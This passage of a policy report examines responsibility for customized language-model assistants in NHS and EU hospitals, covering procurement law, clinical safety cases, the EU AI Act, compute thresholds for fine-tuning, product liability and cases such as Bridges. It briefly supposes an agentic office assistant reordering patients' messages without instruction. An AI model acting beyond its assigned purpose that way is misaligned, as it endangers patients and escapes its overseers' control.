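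The chapter on buying is less detailed. Much of it directs readers to other guidance and to the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing body that became the Government Commercial Agency on 1 April 2026. The chapter lists twelve points to cover when drafting requirements, including data quality, bias, supplier lock-in and intellectual property. None of them concerns a developer replacing the underlying model, and the nearest is a reminder to consider support and maintenance. A hospital that followed the list could still sign a contract with no acceptance test for gaps in the notes and no right to be told when the developer replaces the model. Elsewhere in the Playbook, the government recommends full testing before deployment, regular checks on the live tool and trials of rare or extreme events. A buyer could turn these into contract terms, but would have to read well beyond the buying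 chapter to find them. An update to that chapter was due in April 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption*.

The Playbook also refers buyers to the UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which address central departments but which other public bodies may follow. The Guidelines appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, and some of their advice is dated. For example, they advise buyers to avoid "black box" algorithms, which taken strictly would rule out every leading foundation model. Other advice suits customized models rather well. The Guidelines recommend planning for testing throughout the system's life, because its consequences may become evident only in use, and reviewing the impact assessment whenever the design changes substantially. They don't define a substantial change. A new model version ought to count, but an integrator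 could argue that it changes a component rather than the design.

The Guidelines also recommend giving suppliers a clear problem statement instead of a detailed specification. A trust that applies this carelessly will require only "accurate discharge letters". It can still specify behaviour, for example by requiring that a draft mark a missing medication record, and let bidders decide how to achieve it. Mondaq's *Procuring trust*, a lawyers' note, adds that buyers have to establish the precise use and the part AI plays in it, because the label "AI-powered" does not identify what they are buying.

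### Disclosure and public records

Procurement Policy Note 017, the UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023), deals mainly with suppliers that use AI to write their bids. The February 2025 version is an "information note" for departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies, though an NHS trust may copy it. Only the last of the note's three sample questions, about whether and how AI forms part of the product or service on offer, is relevant to the hospital's problem.

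Buyers may include these questions but should not score the answers. An integrator could truthfully reply that its product uses a large language model without naming the developer or version. Buyers may also write their own questions and score the answers, provided they announce this in the tender documents. A trust that wants to know about the system prompt, the filters and the handling of model updates should add scored questions on them.

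The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments, and the arm's-length bodies within its scope, to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. DSIT's record of GOV.UK Chat follows this standard. The government encourages hospital trusts to publish such records but doesn't require it. The Playbook suggests writing contracts that oblige suppliers to provide the information the standard calls for. This would extend the trust's accountability horizon past the integrator, with little burden on anyone. However, a record would only describe the assistant, not test it, so readers would still depend on the publisher for evidence of how well it behaves.

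UK government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* or explain why they have not. In it, the government favours digital services that it owns and improves in-house, with government acting as the integrator, much as it does for GOV.UK Chat.

### What the Procurement Act adds

The Procurement Act 2023 covers software purchases by NHS trusts as well as by government departments. It applies to procurements, including pilots, that began on or after 24 February 2025. Three of its mechanisms could help a buyer that has specified the right requirements.

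Before signing a contract worth more than £5 million, a buyer must normally set and publish at least three key performance indicators. It must then assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the results. The buyer need not set indicators if it considers that they could not appropriately measure the supplier's performance. The buyer chooses the indicators, so either "available 99.9% of the time" or "flags a missing medication record in 49 of 50 test cases" would satisfy the Act. An assistant for a single trust may well cost less than £5 million, in which case the trust need not set any indicators.

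Before modifying a contract, a buyer must generally publish a contract change notice, with exceptions for small changes in price or length. If a change would materially alter the contract's scope, the buyer needs a permitted ground or a new procurement. These rules apply only when the contract itself changes. If the contract promises "a large language model" and lets the integrator choose it, the developer can replace the model twice a year without triggering the rules. An NHS trust could write the model version into the contract so that every replacement needed agreement, but that would also slow down updates that fix faults. The trust would probably do better to specify the test scores the model must achieve and require notice of each new version.

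The third mechanism is exclusion, which allows a buyer to bar a supplier from a competition because of poor performance on an earlier contract. The grounds include a breach that led to termination, damages or a settlement, and a failure to improve after a proper opportunity. The buyer must also judge that the problem continues or is likely to recur. Buyers generally have to publish a notice of these failures, so later buyers can find out about them. The Act also implies a term into every public contract that lets the buyer terminate if the supplier becomes excludable after the award.

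These sanctions work only if someone can show that the supplier failed a requirement, so vague requirements weaken them too. The sanctions also fall mainly on the integrator. The developer whose update caused the failure may have sold access through a cloud host on standard terms, and its name may never appear in the notice.

### Answering to Parliament

By constitutional convention, a minister must account to Parliament for what the department does, including its use of software it has bought. The minister answers written and oral questions and appears before select committees. Ministers' answers to the Lords about GOV.UK Chat are a routine example. A minister cannot refuse to answer because a supplier trained the model, but can pass on only what officials know. For a bought system, that depends on what the contract obliges the supplier to disclose.

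Each department also has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), who is personally responsible to Parliament for how the department spends public money. *Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook, sets four tests for spending: regularity (which includes having legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister wants to go ahead with a purchase that fails a test, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction, which makes the decision the minister's own. The National Audit Office may examine the purchase later, and the accounting officer then answers for it before the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee.

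Feasibility probably matters most for a customized model. An accounting officer who approves an assistant should be able to point to evidence that it would behave as required and explain what happens when the developer retires the model. The officer can do both without knowing how the developer trained the model, but only if the buyer asked for tests and exit terms before signing.

A hospital trust answers to Parliament less directly. Its chief executive is accountable for the trust's money, its board is accountable for the quality of care, and the Health Secretary keeps ministerial responsibility for the health service as a whole. NHS England, which writes most of the guidance that the trust follows, is due to be abolished. The Department of Health and Social Care said in May 2026 that this requires an Act of Parliament and that NHS England will keep its statutory functions until then (DHSC,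 2026). Parliamentary committees can invite a supplier's executives to give evidence, but the supplier's regular duty to explain itself is to the buyer, under the contract.

### Two safety cases for one assistant

The NHS also divides safety work on health IT systems between two standards. DCB0129 covers the manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the trusts, GP practices and care providers that deploy the systems. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a hazard log of the ways the system could harm patients, and writes a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

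NHS England is inconsistent about how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes clinical risk management work as "legally required", and the overview of NHS England's 2026 consultation calls both standards mandatory. The consultation's supporting paper, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, says more exactly that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards. In public law, this means they must consider the standards properly and have a good reason for any departure, which is a weaker duty than having to comply.

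Parliament has since created stronger powers. Since July 2025 the law has provided for a duty to comply with such standards, and since February 2026 that duty has been able to extend to IT providers. The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018 and impose only the weaker duty, though NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

In the hospital example, the integrator most naturally counts as the manufacturer, because it makes the product that the trust deploys. The developer of the general-purpose model probably falls outside both standards, since it neither makes nor deploys a health IT system. A trust that builds its own assistant, as Imperial's team did with its prototype, is both manufacturer and deployer.

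When a letter fails to mention a stopped blood thinner, as in the example, the integrator records the hazard in its log, with possible causes in its own software, the host's filter and the model. It adds controls, such as a prompt that makes the draft flag any missing medication record, and tests whether they work. The trust may ask for the resulting safety case report, as Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*.

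The trust then examines what the integrator cannot know. For example, two wards might record medication changes in a separate system that the assistant doesn't read, or a night doctor might sign twenty letters in an hour. The trust could have a pharmacist check letters for patients on blood thinners, or keep the assistant off those two wards until someone connects the records.

This suits a customized model fairly well, because the trust has to consider the assembled system in the place where staff will use it. But the trust's safety case depends on the integrator's, which depends on a model the integrator did not train. If both safety cases rely on the developer's published test results, they share any gap in those results.

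### Who redoes the safety case after a change

DCB0160 requires a health organisation to apply its risk management process to modifications and updates of a deployed system, and DCB0129 puts a matching duty on the manufacturer. Neither standard mentions prompts or foundation models, so both parties have to apply the standards' general wording to them.

When the developer replaces the model, the integrator's product changes, so the integrator should reopen its safety case first. Most entries in the hazard log depend on how the model summarizes a record or handles missing information, so the integrator needs to repeat most of the tests. The trust then reviews its own safety case using the results. The developer probably has no obligations under either standard, even though it made the change.

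The same order applies when the integrator rewords the system prompt, although a small edit may need only tests of the hazards it could affect. After Imperial's experience of redrafting a prompt, an integrator would struggle to argue that a prompt is just a setting whose wording cannot affect safety.

The position is less clear when the trust's own staff edit a template, switch on an option or connect a new source of records. Safehand, a clinical safety consultancy, argues in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 4* (2025) that such changes can introduce new hazards. It proposes extending the DCB0160 duty to "any changes to how the system is implemented", which would cover most of the customization a trust does itself. Until NHS England adopts something like this wording, a prudent trust would act as though it already applied. The trust should also tell the integrator about its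 changes, because the integrator's safety case may assume the original settings.

Fine-tuning on the trust's old letters changes the model itself, so the integrator needs to redo its safety case for the altered product, and the trust needs to redo its own for using that product. If the trust does the fine-tuning, it arguably becomes the manufacturer of the altered version and takes on the DCB0129 work as well.

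All of these duties depend on somebody noticing the change. According to Safehand, healthcare organisations often have trouble detecting changes and manufacturers occasionally do, and a safety team that does not know about a planned change cannot assess it beforehand. This applies even to ordinary hospital software. Hosted models also undergo unannounced changes, such as an adjusted filter, so the trust still needs to rerun its test cases regularly.

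It would help to agree in advance which changes trigger which tests. The UK Government's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* calls it particularly important for manufacturers of AI medical devices to define beforehand how they will manage and control changes. An integrator could do the same for the assistant, whether or not it counts as a medical device.

### AI scribes and the supplier registry

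NHS England's most specific advice on language models is its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version. These products listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note or letter. The guidance applies to the hospital's assistant only by analogy, because the assistant works from written notes. The hazards are much the same, though: missing information, misread context and clinicians who trust the draft too much.

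The guidance covers one alignment property directly. A product built on a language model may take on unintended functions, or a user's instructions may push it beyond its purpose, for example into suggesting a diagnosis. Suppliers on NHS England's registry must add safeguards to keep the output within its intended use. This is close to the hospital's second requirement, that the assistant only draft and sort.

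The trust should complete its own DCB0160 documents, confirm that the supplier has completed DCB0129, and have users approve every output before anyone acts on it. After launch, it should keep monitoring the product with data that it collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer. It should also assess for itself whether the supplier has classified the product correctly under medical device law. A pilot may last up to four months, and everyone involved must still comply with the requirements during it.

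NHS England notes that there is little case law on AI. It warns that liability for clinical negligence may default to the trust if nobody can establish which party is liable or if a supplier lacks sufficient cover, because the trust cannot delegate its duty of care to patients. A clear contract can reduce the trust's financial exposure.

NHS England's registry of self-certified ambient voice technology suppliers opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers. The announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to use it. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. In Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*, Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes.

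Suppliers certify themselves. The official notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), lists what each must submit:

- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, the NHS's baseline check on matters such as clinical safety, data protection and security, with certificates;
- proof of Class 1 medical device registration (the lowest risk class) and of safety monitoring after launch;
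- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study;
- a document on performance and monitoring that covers the model's accuracy and control, boundaries and bias;
- a demonstration video of up to three minutes for each capability;
- prices, product literature and a form on integration with patient records;
- a signed declaration of capability, functionality and performance.

A purchasing hub checks that the submission is complete and gives feedback on the videos, but it doesn't test the products. Since the supplier films its own demonstration, the video can show a trust what the product does when it works well, but not how often it guesses at missing information. The signed declaration may be more useful, because a trust could write it into the contract and hold the supplier to it.

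NHS England is inconsistent about how much weight a listing carries. It states that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making, and the scribe guidance adds that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers. Yet the same guidance describes the registry as "an accepted list of suppliers", and a busy trust could easily mistake a place on a national list for approval. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, part of another assurance scheme, comes closer to what a trust needs because it sets a standard for the contents of safety documents. They must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make an informed risk assessment, and the hazard log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring.

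Trusts also have few examples to copy. In its scribe guidance, NHS England said it would publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026. Its later page, *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, lists the remaining guidance, including example hazard logs and safety cases, for release across 2026 and 2027.

### Where the documents stand

| Document | Force | Must a hospital trust follow it? | Status in December 2026 |
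|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement Act 2023 | Law | Yes | In force since 24 February 2025 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Legal duty to have regard | It must have regard to them | 2018 versions; consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026 |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Mandatory policy for central government | No | In use |
| Digital, Data and Technology Playbook | Comply or explain, for central government | No | In use |
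| AI Playbook | Advice | No | February 2025 text; new buying chapter planned for April 2026 |
| Guidelines for AI procurement | Advice | No | Text of June 2020 |
| Procurement Policy Note 017 | Information note for central government | No | February 2025 version |
| AI scribe guidance | Advice | No | Version 2; further templates due by 2027 |
| AI scribe supplier registry | Voluntary self-certification | No | 30 suppliers in October; open to new ones |

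### Guidance or a clause

One argument for guidance is that a buyer that knows its service can write better requirements than a central office could. A chatbot on a council website, for example, needs different tests from an assistant that sorts reports of chest pain. Guidance also leaves buyers room to negotiate. A large developer may refuse a national clause outright, as American contractors warned, but accept a few specific promises for a customer it wants.

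The British record gives little support to one argument for guidance, that officials can update it quickly, without legislation or a fight with industry. The Guidelines date from 2020 and the safety standards from 2018, while GSA took its clause from first draft to final text in about seven months and changed it considerably in that time.

A contract clause doesn't depend on each buyer's skill. It would give a small trust the same right to test and suspend an assistant as a large department, even if the trust hadn't thought to ask for it. A clause can also cover a tool that arrives inside office software, where British advice on drafting requirements does little to help because the hospital never drafted any. But a right to test is of little use unless the hospital runs tests. GSA's clause also leaves the buyer to specify the guardrails, whereas DCB0160 at least requires a trust to write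 down how the system could harm someone.

Combining standard terms with requirements set by each buyer would probably serve the hospital better than either alone. Standard terms have a precedent in British procurement, because Parliament has already implied into every public contract a right to terminate when a supplier becomes excludable. The government could add terms on access for testing the configured system, notice of model changes and a power to suspend, perhaps through the Government Commercial Agency's agreements, and leave each buyer to specify the behaviour it needs. NHS England could use its newer powers to make the integrator's safety work compulsory. Trusts without their own testers would still need outside help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) was meant to encourage a market in independent checks, but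 GOV.UK now labels it as a paper from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026.

Guidance shows what officials want buyers to do, but it is weak evidence of what buyers actually do. People who work with the NHS safety standards doubt that practice matches the guidance. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers consistently said the mechanisms for securing compliance were insufficient. They asked for better tracking and clearer consequences, and every group said AI governance was a gap in the standards. People who join a focus group on safety standards probably take them more seriously than most, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

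Purchasing data raise a similar doubt about central advice. Public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts, worth over £500 million, without any competitive process since Labour took office in July 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), which used figures from the data firm Sell to State. The Act allows direct awards in some circumstances, and a buyer making one can still test the system thoroughly, but it has no rival bids against which to compare the supplier's answers about its model.

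## Laws and court rulings on responsibility for a modified system

Companies can agree by contract who reimburses whom after a failure, but they cannot change whom the law treats as the system's maker. Under product law, someone who alters a product enough has long taken on the maker's duties, and the EU now has versions of that rule for AI. It is hard to decide whether adding a sentence to a system prompt, or training on a few thousand old letters, alters a system enough. Britain and the United States have no such rule for AI in general, and the closest reasoning there comes from medical device law and from court cases about facial recognition, teachers' scores and a helicopter hatch.

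### When a buyer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The provider of a "high-risk" system must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs.

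Emergency patient triage is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so an assistant that moves a report of chest pain up the queue is probably covered. Drafting discharge letters is not on the list. The Act doesn't bind an English trust that treats patients in England, so the discussion of EU rules assumes that the hypothetical hospital is in Dublin.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current wording of the rule on changing roles. A deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

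- putting its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- making a substantial modification to a system that is high-risk and stays high-risk;
- changing the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The integrator is a provider from the start because it builds and sells a triage product. The hospital could also become a provider by fine-tuning that product. It could even become one without buying a triage product, if its nurses began pasting patients' messages into a general office assistant and asking which were urgent.

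Lawyers disagree about how easily that happens. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) argues that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department runs a few job candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if people check the results. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) finds the line less clear where staff use an assistant only to summarise or compare applications, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. That paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels research centre that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Hacker and Holweg's reading looks more protective, but it would be hard for a hospital to apply. A ward can't carry out a conformity assessment on an office assistant, so in practice the hospital would have to ban the use and check whether staff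 complied.

The rule fits badly in a case CERRE also describes, where a general-purpose system with tools and planning abilities drifts into a high-risk activity that nobody assigned to it. If the hospital's office assistant started reordering patients' messages without being instructed to, no person would have changed its purpose.

When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the first provider loses that role for that system but must still help the new provider. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, its duties include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. Without these duties, a hospital could obtain such help only by negotiating. The first provider can avoid them simply by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission's draft guidelines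 of 2026 would restrict a similar way of avoiding obligations. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider could not exclude high-risk uses merely in its terms of service while its marketing or examples promoted them.

Article 25 also requires an integrator and the developer that supplies it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. This requirement is broader than the American GSA clause, which covers a subcontractor only if it handles government data.

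### Changes that the provider foresaw

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the maker can skip tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new guard rail, but it is harder to apply to a language model because a change aimed at tone may also affect how the model handles missing information.

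Much therefore depends on which changes the provider foresaw. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, which determines who has to reassess later. The integrator could state at the outset that it will move to the developer's successor models if they pass 200 named test cases, and replacing the model would then probably not be a substantial modification. If the integrator assesses only one model version and says nothing about local fine-tuning, a hospital that fine-tunes may have to carry out the next assessment itself. A buyer should read the list of foreseen changes before signing, because it affects who will have to carry out later assessments.

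CERRE proposes that official guidance should count changes to filters, changes to human oversight and new system prompts that unlock capabilities as relevant changes, alongside fine-tuning. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

Even good guidance would leave a gap where AI systems use one another's outputs. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The vendor of one system, which scores patients' risk before surgery, recalibrates it on newer data under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Another system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it. No vendor has made a substantial modification, but the risk to patients has changed. Only the hospital is in a position to notice, because it alone runs all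 four systems.

### A third of the original compute

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever the models are used for. They must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model and reduce its dangers.

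The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier's own training uses more than a third of the compute (the amount of arithmetic) used to train the original model.

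For many language models, the Commission approximates training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. C is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes one of the Commission's examples, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters that its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens. If the hospital makes three passes over 5,000 old letters of 1,000 tokens each, it trains the model on 15 million tokens.

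| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 1.7 billion × 15 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold is 800,000 times larger than the fine-tuning run, so the hospital would need four billion letters to reach it. The model's size has no direct effect on this ratio because the number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, leaving only the amount of text.

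A customer that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed figure instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. If the hospital ran the same letters through a trillion-parameter model, it would use about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/37,000 of the higher figure. If it fine-tuned through the developer's online service, it might not count as the modifier, since the Commission regards control of the model's parameters as an important factor.

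The amount of compute used in training is a poor guide to what the model learned. If the 5,000 letters came from doctors who didn't point out missing information, the model could learn not to point it out either. Experiments have found that small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour broadly. Hacker and Holweg add that retrieved documents, filters and system prompts don't correlate with compute. The Imperial team improved its letters without any training compute.

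In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) described two ways to judge a modified model. A regulator could measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or it could rely on a proxy such as compute. Because the link between proxies and behaviour was uncertain, they recommended experiments to check that proxies predict changes in behaviour. They knew of no technique for setting an upper limit in advance on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model, and doubted that one would be developed soon.

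Still, the Commission's test is defensible because it is predictable and easy to apply, and because it would make little sense to demand a copyright policy from a hospital for training on its own letters. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then they need to document only their own changes. It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The test settles only who is responsible for the paperwork about a model, so "one third" is not a general safe harbour. Article 25 can still make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, and therefore responsible for checking its assistant, however little compute it used.

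Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a structured assessment of consequences, either of which could on its own make the modifier a provider. Under their test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually not make the modifier a provider, while connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would. This tracks risk better than compute alone, but it relies on someone foreseeing the harm, and fine-tuning is troublesome largely because its effects surprise people. Running the same test cases before and after the change would catch some of the effects nobody foresaw.

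### Postponed dates and model clauses

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The July amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reported the same dates while the amendment was still a proposal. A Dublin hospital that fine-tunes a triage assistant today therefore has a year before the Act's provider duties can apply to it.

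A public buyer can get some of the same protection earlier by contract. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission has published EU model contractual clauses for buying AI, most recently in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract, and the supplier agrees to much of what the Act requires of a provider, including risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight and help explaining how the system works.

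The clauses are voluntary and leave out acceptance, payment, intellectual property and liability. They would give a hospital a good list of duties, but the hospital would still have to write the acceptance test and decide what happens if the assistant fails it. GSA's clause is nearly the reverse, since it includes a right to suspend and a figure for decommissioning costs but only limited duties on behaviour.

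### Compensation for an injured patient

A regulator's fine does not compensate a patient harmed by a letter that failed to mention that a blood thinner had been stopped. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury and some damage to property or data caused by a defective product, without having to prove negligence. It expressly covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

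Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Under the official definition on EUR-Lex, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

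That definition does not depend on compute. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act supplies the missing threshold, so that every new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. This is difficult to apply to a tool that only drafts letters, because if the tool is not high-risk, nobody has done a conformity assessment against which to compare the change. The Directive's own two conditions seem the more natural test. A fine-tune that made the tool fill gaps in its drafts with guesses would arguably meet both, because it changes performance and creates a hazard. The hospital would then be the manufacturer of the altered product, even though its fine-tuning used less than a millionth of the original compute.

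A hospital that never sold the assistant could still count as its manufacturer. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer, as quoted by the legal information service DataGuidance, includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

A modifier is not liable for a defect in a part of the product that its change did not affect. The developer of a component can likewise avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions. For AI, Hacker and Holweg propose settling such disputes by comparing the modified model with the original. If the original doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of trials, the modification caused it and the customizer is liable. If the original produces it too, the developer is liable, and if both contributed, they may share liability.

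The comparison is sensible, but it requires access to the original model, and the hospital can't rerun a hosted model that its developer has retired. Before fine-tuning, the hospital should record how the model handles its test cases, because that record may later be the only evidence of what the hospital's changes did.

The patient doesn't need to win this argument before suing. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. This partly solves the problem of many hands, because it gives the companies that hold the evidence a reason to produce it.

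Courts began to work out duties for automated text well before the Directive. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act against defamatory search suggestions once it knew of them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies both to those who build language models and to those who customize them.

Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive and doesn't clearly cover software supplied without a physical product. The Law Commission began reviewing the law in 2025. For now, an injured English patient would more likely sue the NHS trust for negligence than claim under the Act.

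### Medical devices that change

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define the manufacturer as whoever is responsible for a device sold under their own name. The definition also covers anyone who gives a ready-made product a medical purpose in order to sell it as a medical device. The integrator fits this definition closely if its assistant counts as a device, and a tool that ranks patients by urgency probably does. A developer that makes no medical claims for its general-purpose model falls outside the definition.

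When the developer replaces the model, the integrator is still the manufacturer and must determine whether its device still meets the requirements. It makes that judgement alone for the lowest risk class, but for higher classes an independent certifier, called an approved body, must review significant changes.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator, warns that modifying a device, or using it for a purpose its maker did not intend, may count as manufacturing a new one. But the regulations mainly cover devices placed on the market, so an NHS trust that fine-tunes a device and keeps the altered version for its own patients generally needs no certification. The trust takes on the manufacturer's responsibility but has to rely on NHS clinical safety standards in place of the outside check a manufacturer would face. EU law, which still applies in Northern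 Ireland, is stricter. It lists people who modify a device among those who can take on the manufacturer's duties, and it sets conditions for devices that hospitals make for themselves.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-developed method for handling expected changes. A maker normally needs a new authorization for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

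The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, divides a plan for changing a device into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

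For the message-sorting assistant, an integrator might plan to adopt a newer version of the same developer's model. Its protocol could require the new version to put at least 98 of 100 urgent test messages at the top of the queue, with no worse results for older patients or for people writing in poor English. If the new version put only 96 there, the plan would not cover it, and the integrator would have to keep the old model, fix the problem or apply for a new authorization.

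The plan's main virtue is that the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows how the new model will score. The plan fits hosted models less well, because the FDA expects a description of how the maker will retrain the model, and an integrator that rents a model can describe only the tests. The FDA might or might not accept a plan to adopt whatever the developer releases next, provided it passes those tests. A plan also can't keep a retired model running, so if the replacement fails the tests, the integrator may have no lawful version left to offer. Congress has also excluded some administrative and clinical decision software from device law, so the FDA may never review a letter-drafting tool.

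### Bridges and the vendor's secret data

English judges have not ruled on a customized foundation model, but *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) involved a public body that could not inspect the inner workings of its vendor's product. The police had used software from the Japanese company NEC to scan faces in Cardiff and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the cameras had twice captured his image unlawfully.

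The Court of Appeal agreed with him on three of five grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which also made the force's data protection assessment deficient. The third ground matters most for procurement. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, so it had breached the duty of British public bodies to have due regard to equality when they carry out their functions.

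NEC would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought that might be understandable, but it didn't help the force, which could not delegate its equality duty. The force had never checked the software for unacceptable bias, either directly or through independent verification. It also pointed out that officers looked at every match before acting, but the judges did not accept this as enough, because people make mistakes in identification too. They ruled that the force had broken the law by failing to check for bias, though they did not find that the software was biased.

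Much of this reasoning should also apply to an NHS trust, which owes the same duty. A trust that had never tested whether its assistant ranks messages in broken English below fluent ones could hardly defend itself by citing the developer's trade secrets. A doctor's signature on each letter would not be a complete defence either. The duty continues after the first test, so the trust ought to check again after a new model version or a round of fine-tuning. It can do this without the training data by sending the assistant pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms in fluent and broken English, then comparing their positions in the queue.

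The ruling has clear limits. The equality duty covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so it gives no general right to an assistant that admits uncertainty or stays within its authority. The duty requires proper consideration but does not guarantee a result. The court was considering a new and controversial police power, and might expect a public body to inquire less into a drafting tool. Bridges obtained a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which holds a public body to account but does not compensate anyone.

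### Houston and the score that nobody could check

American courts address similar problems under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district used scores from the software company SAS to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores.

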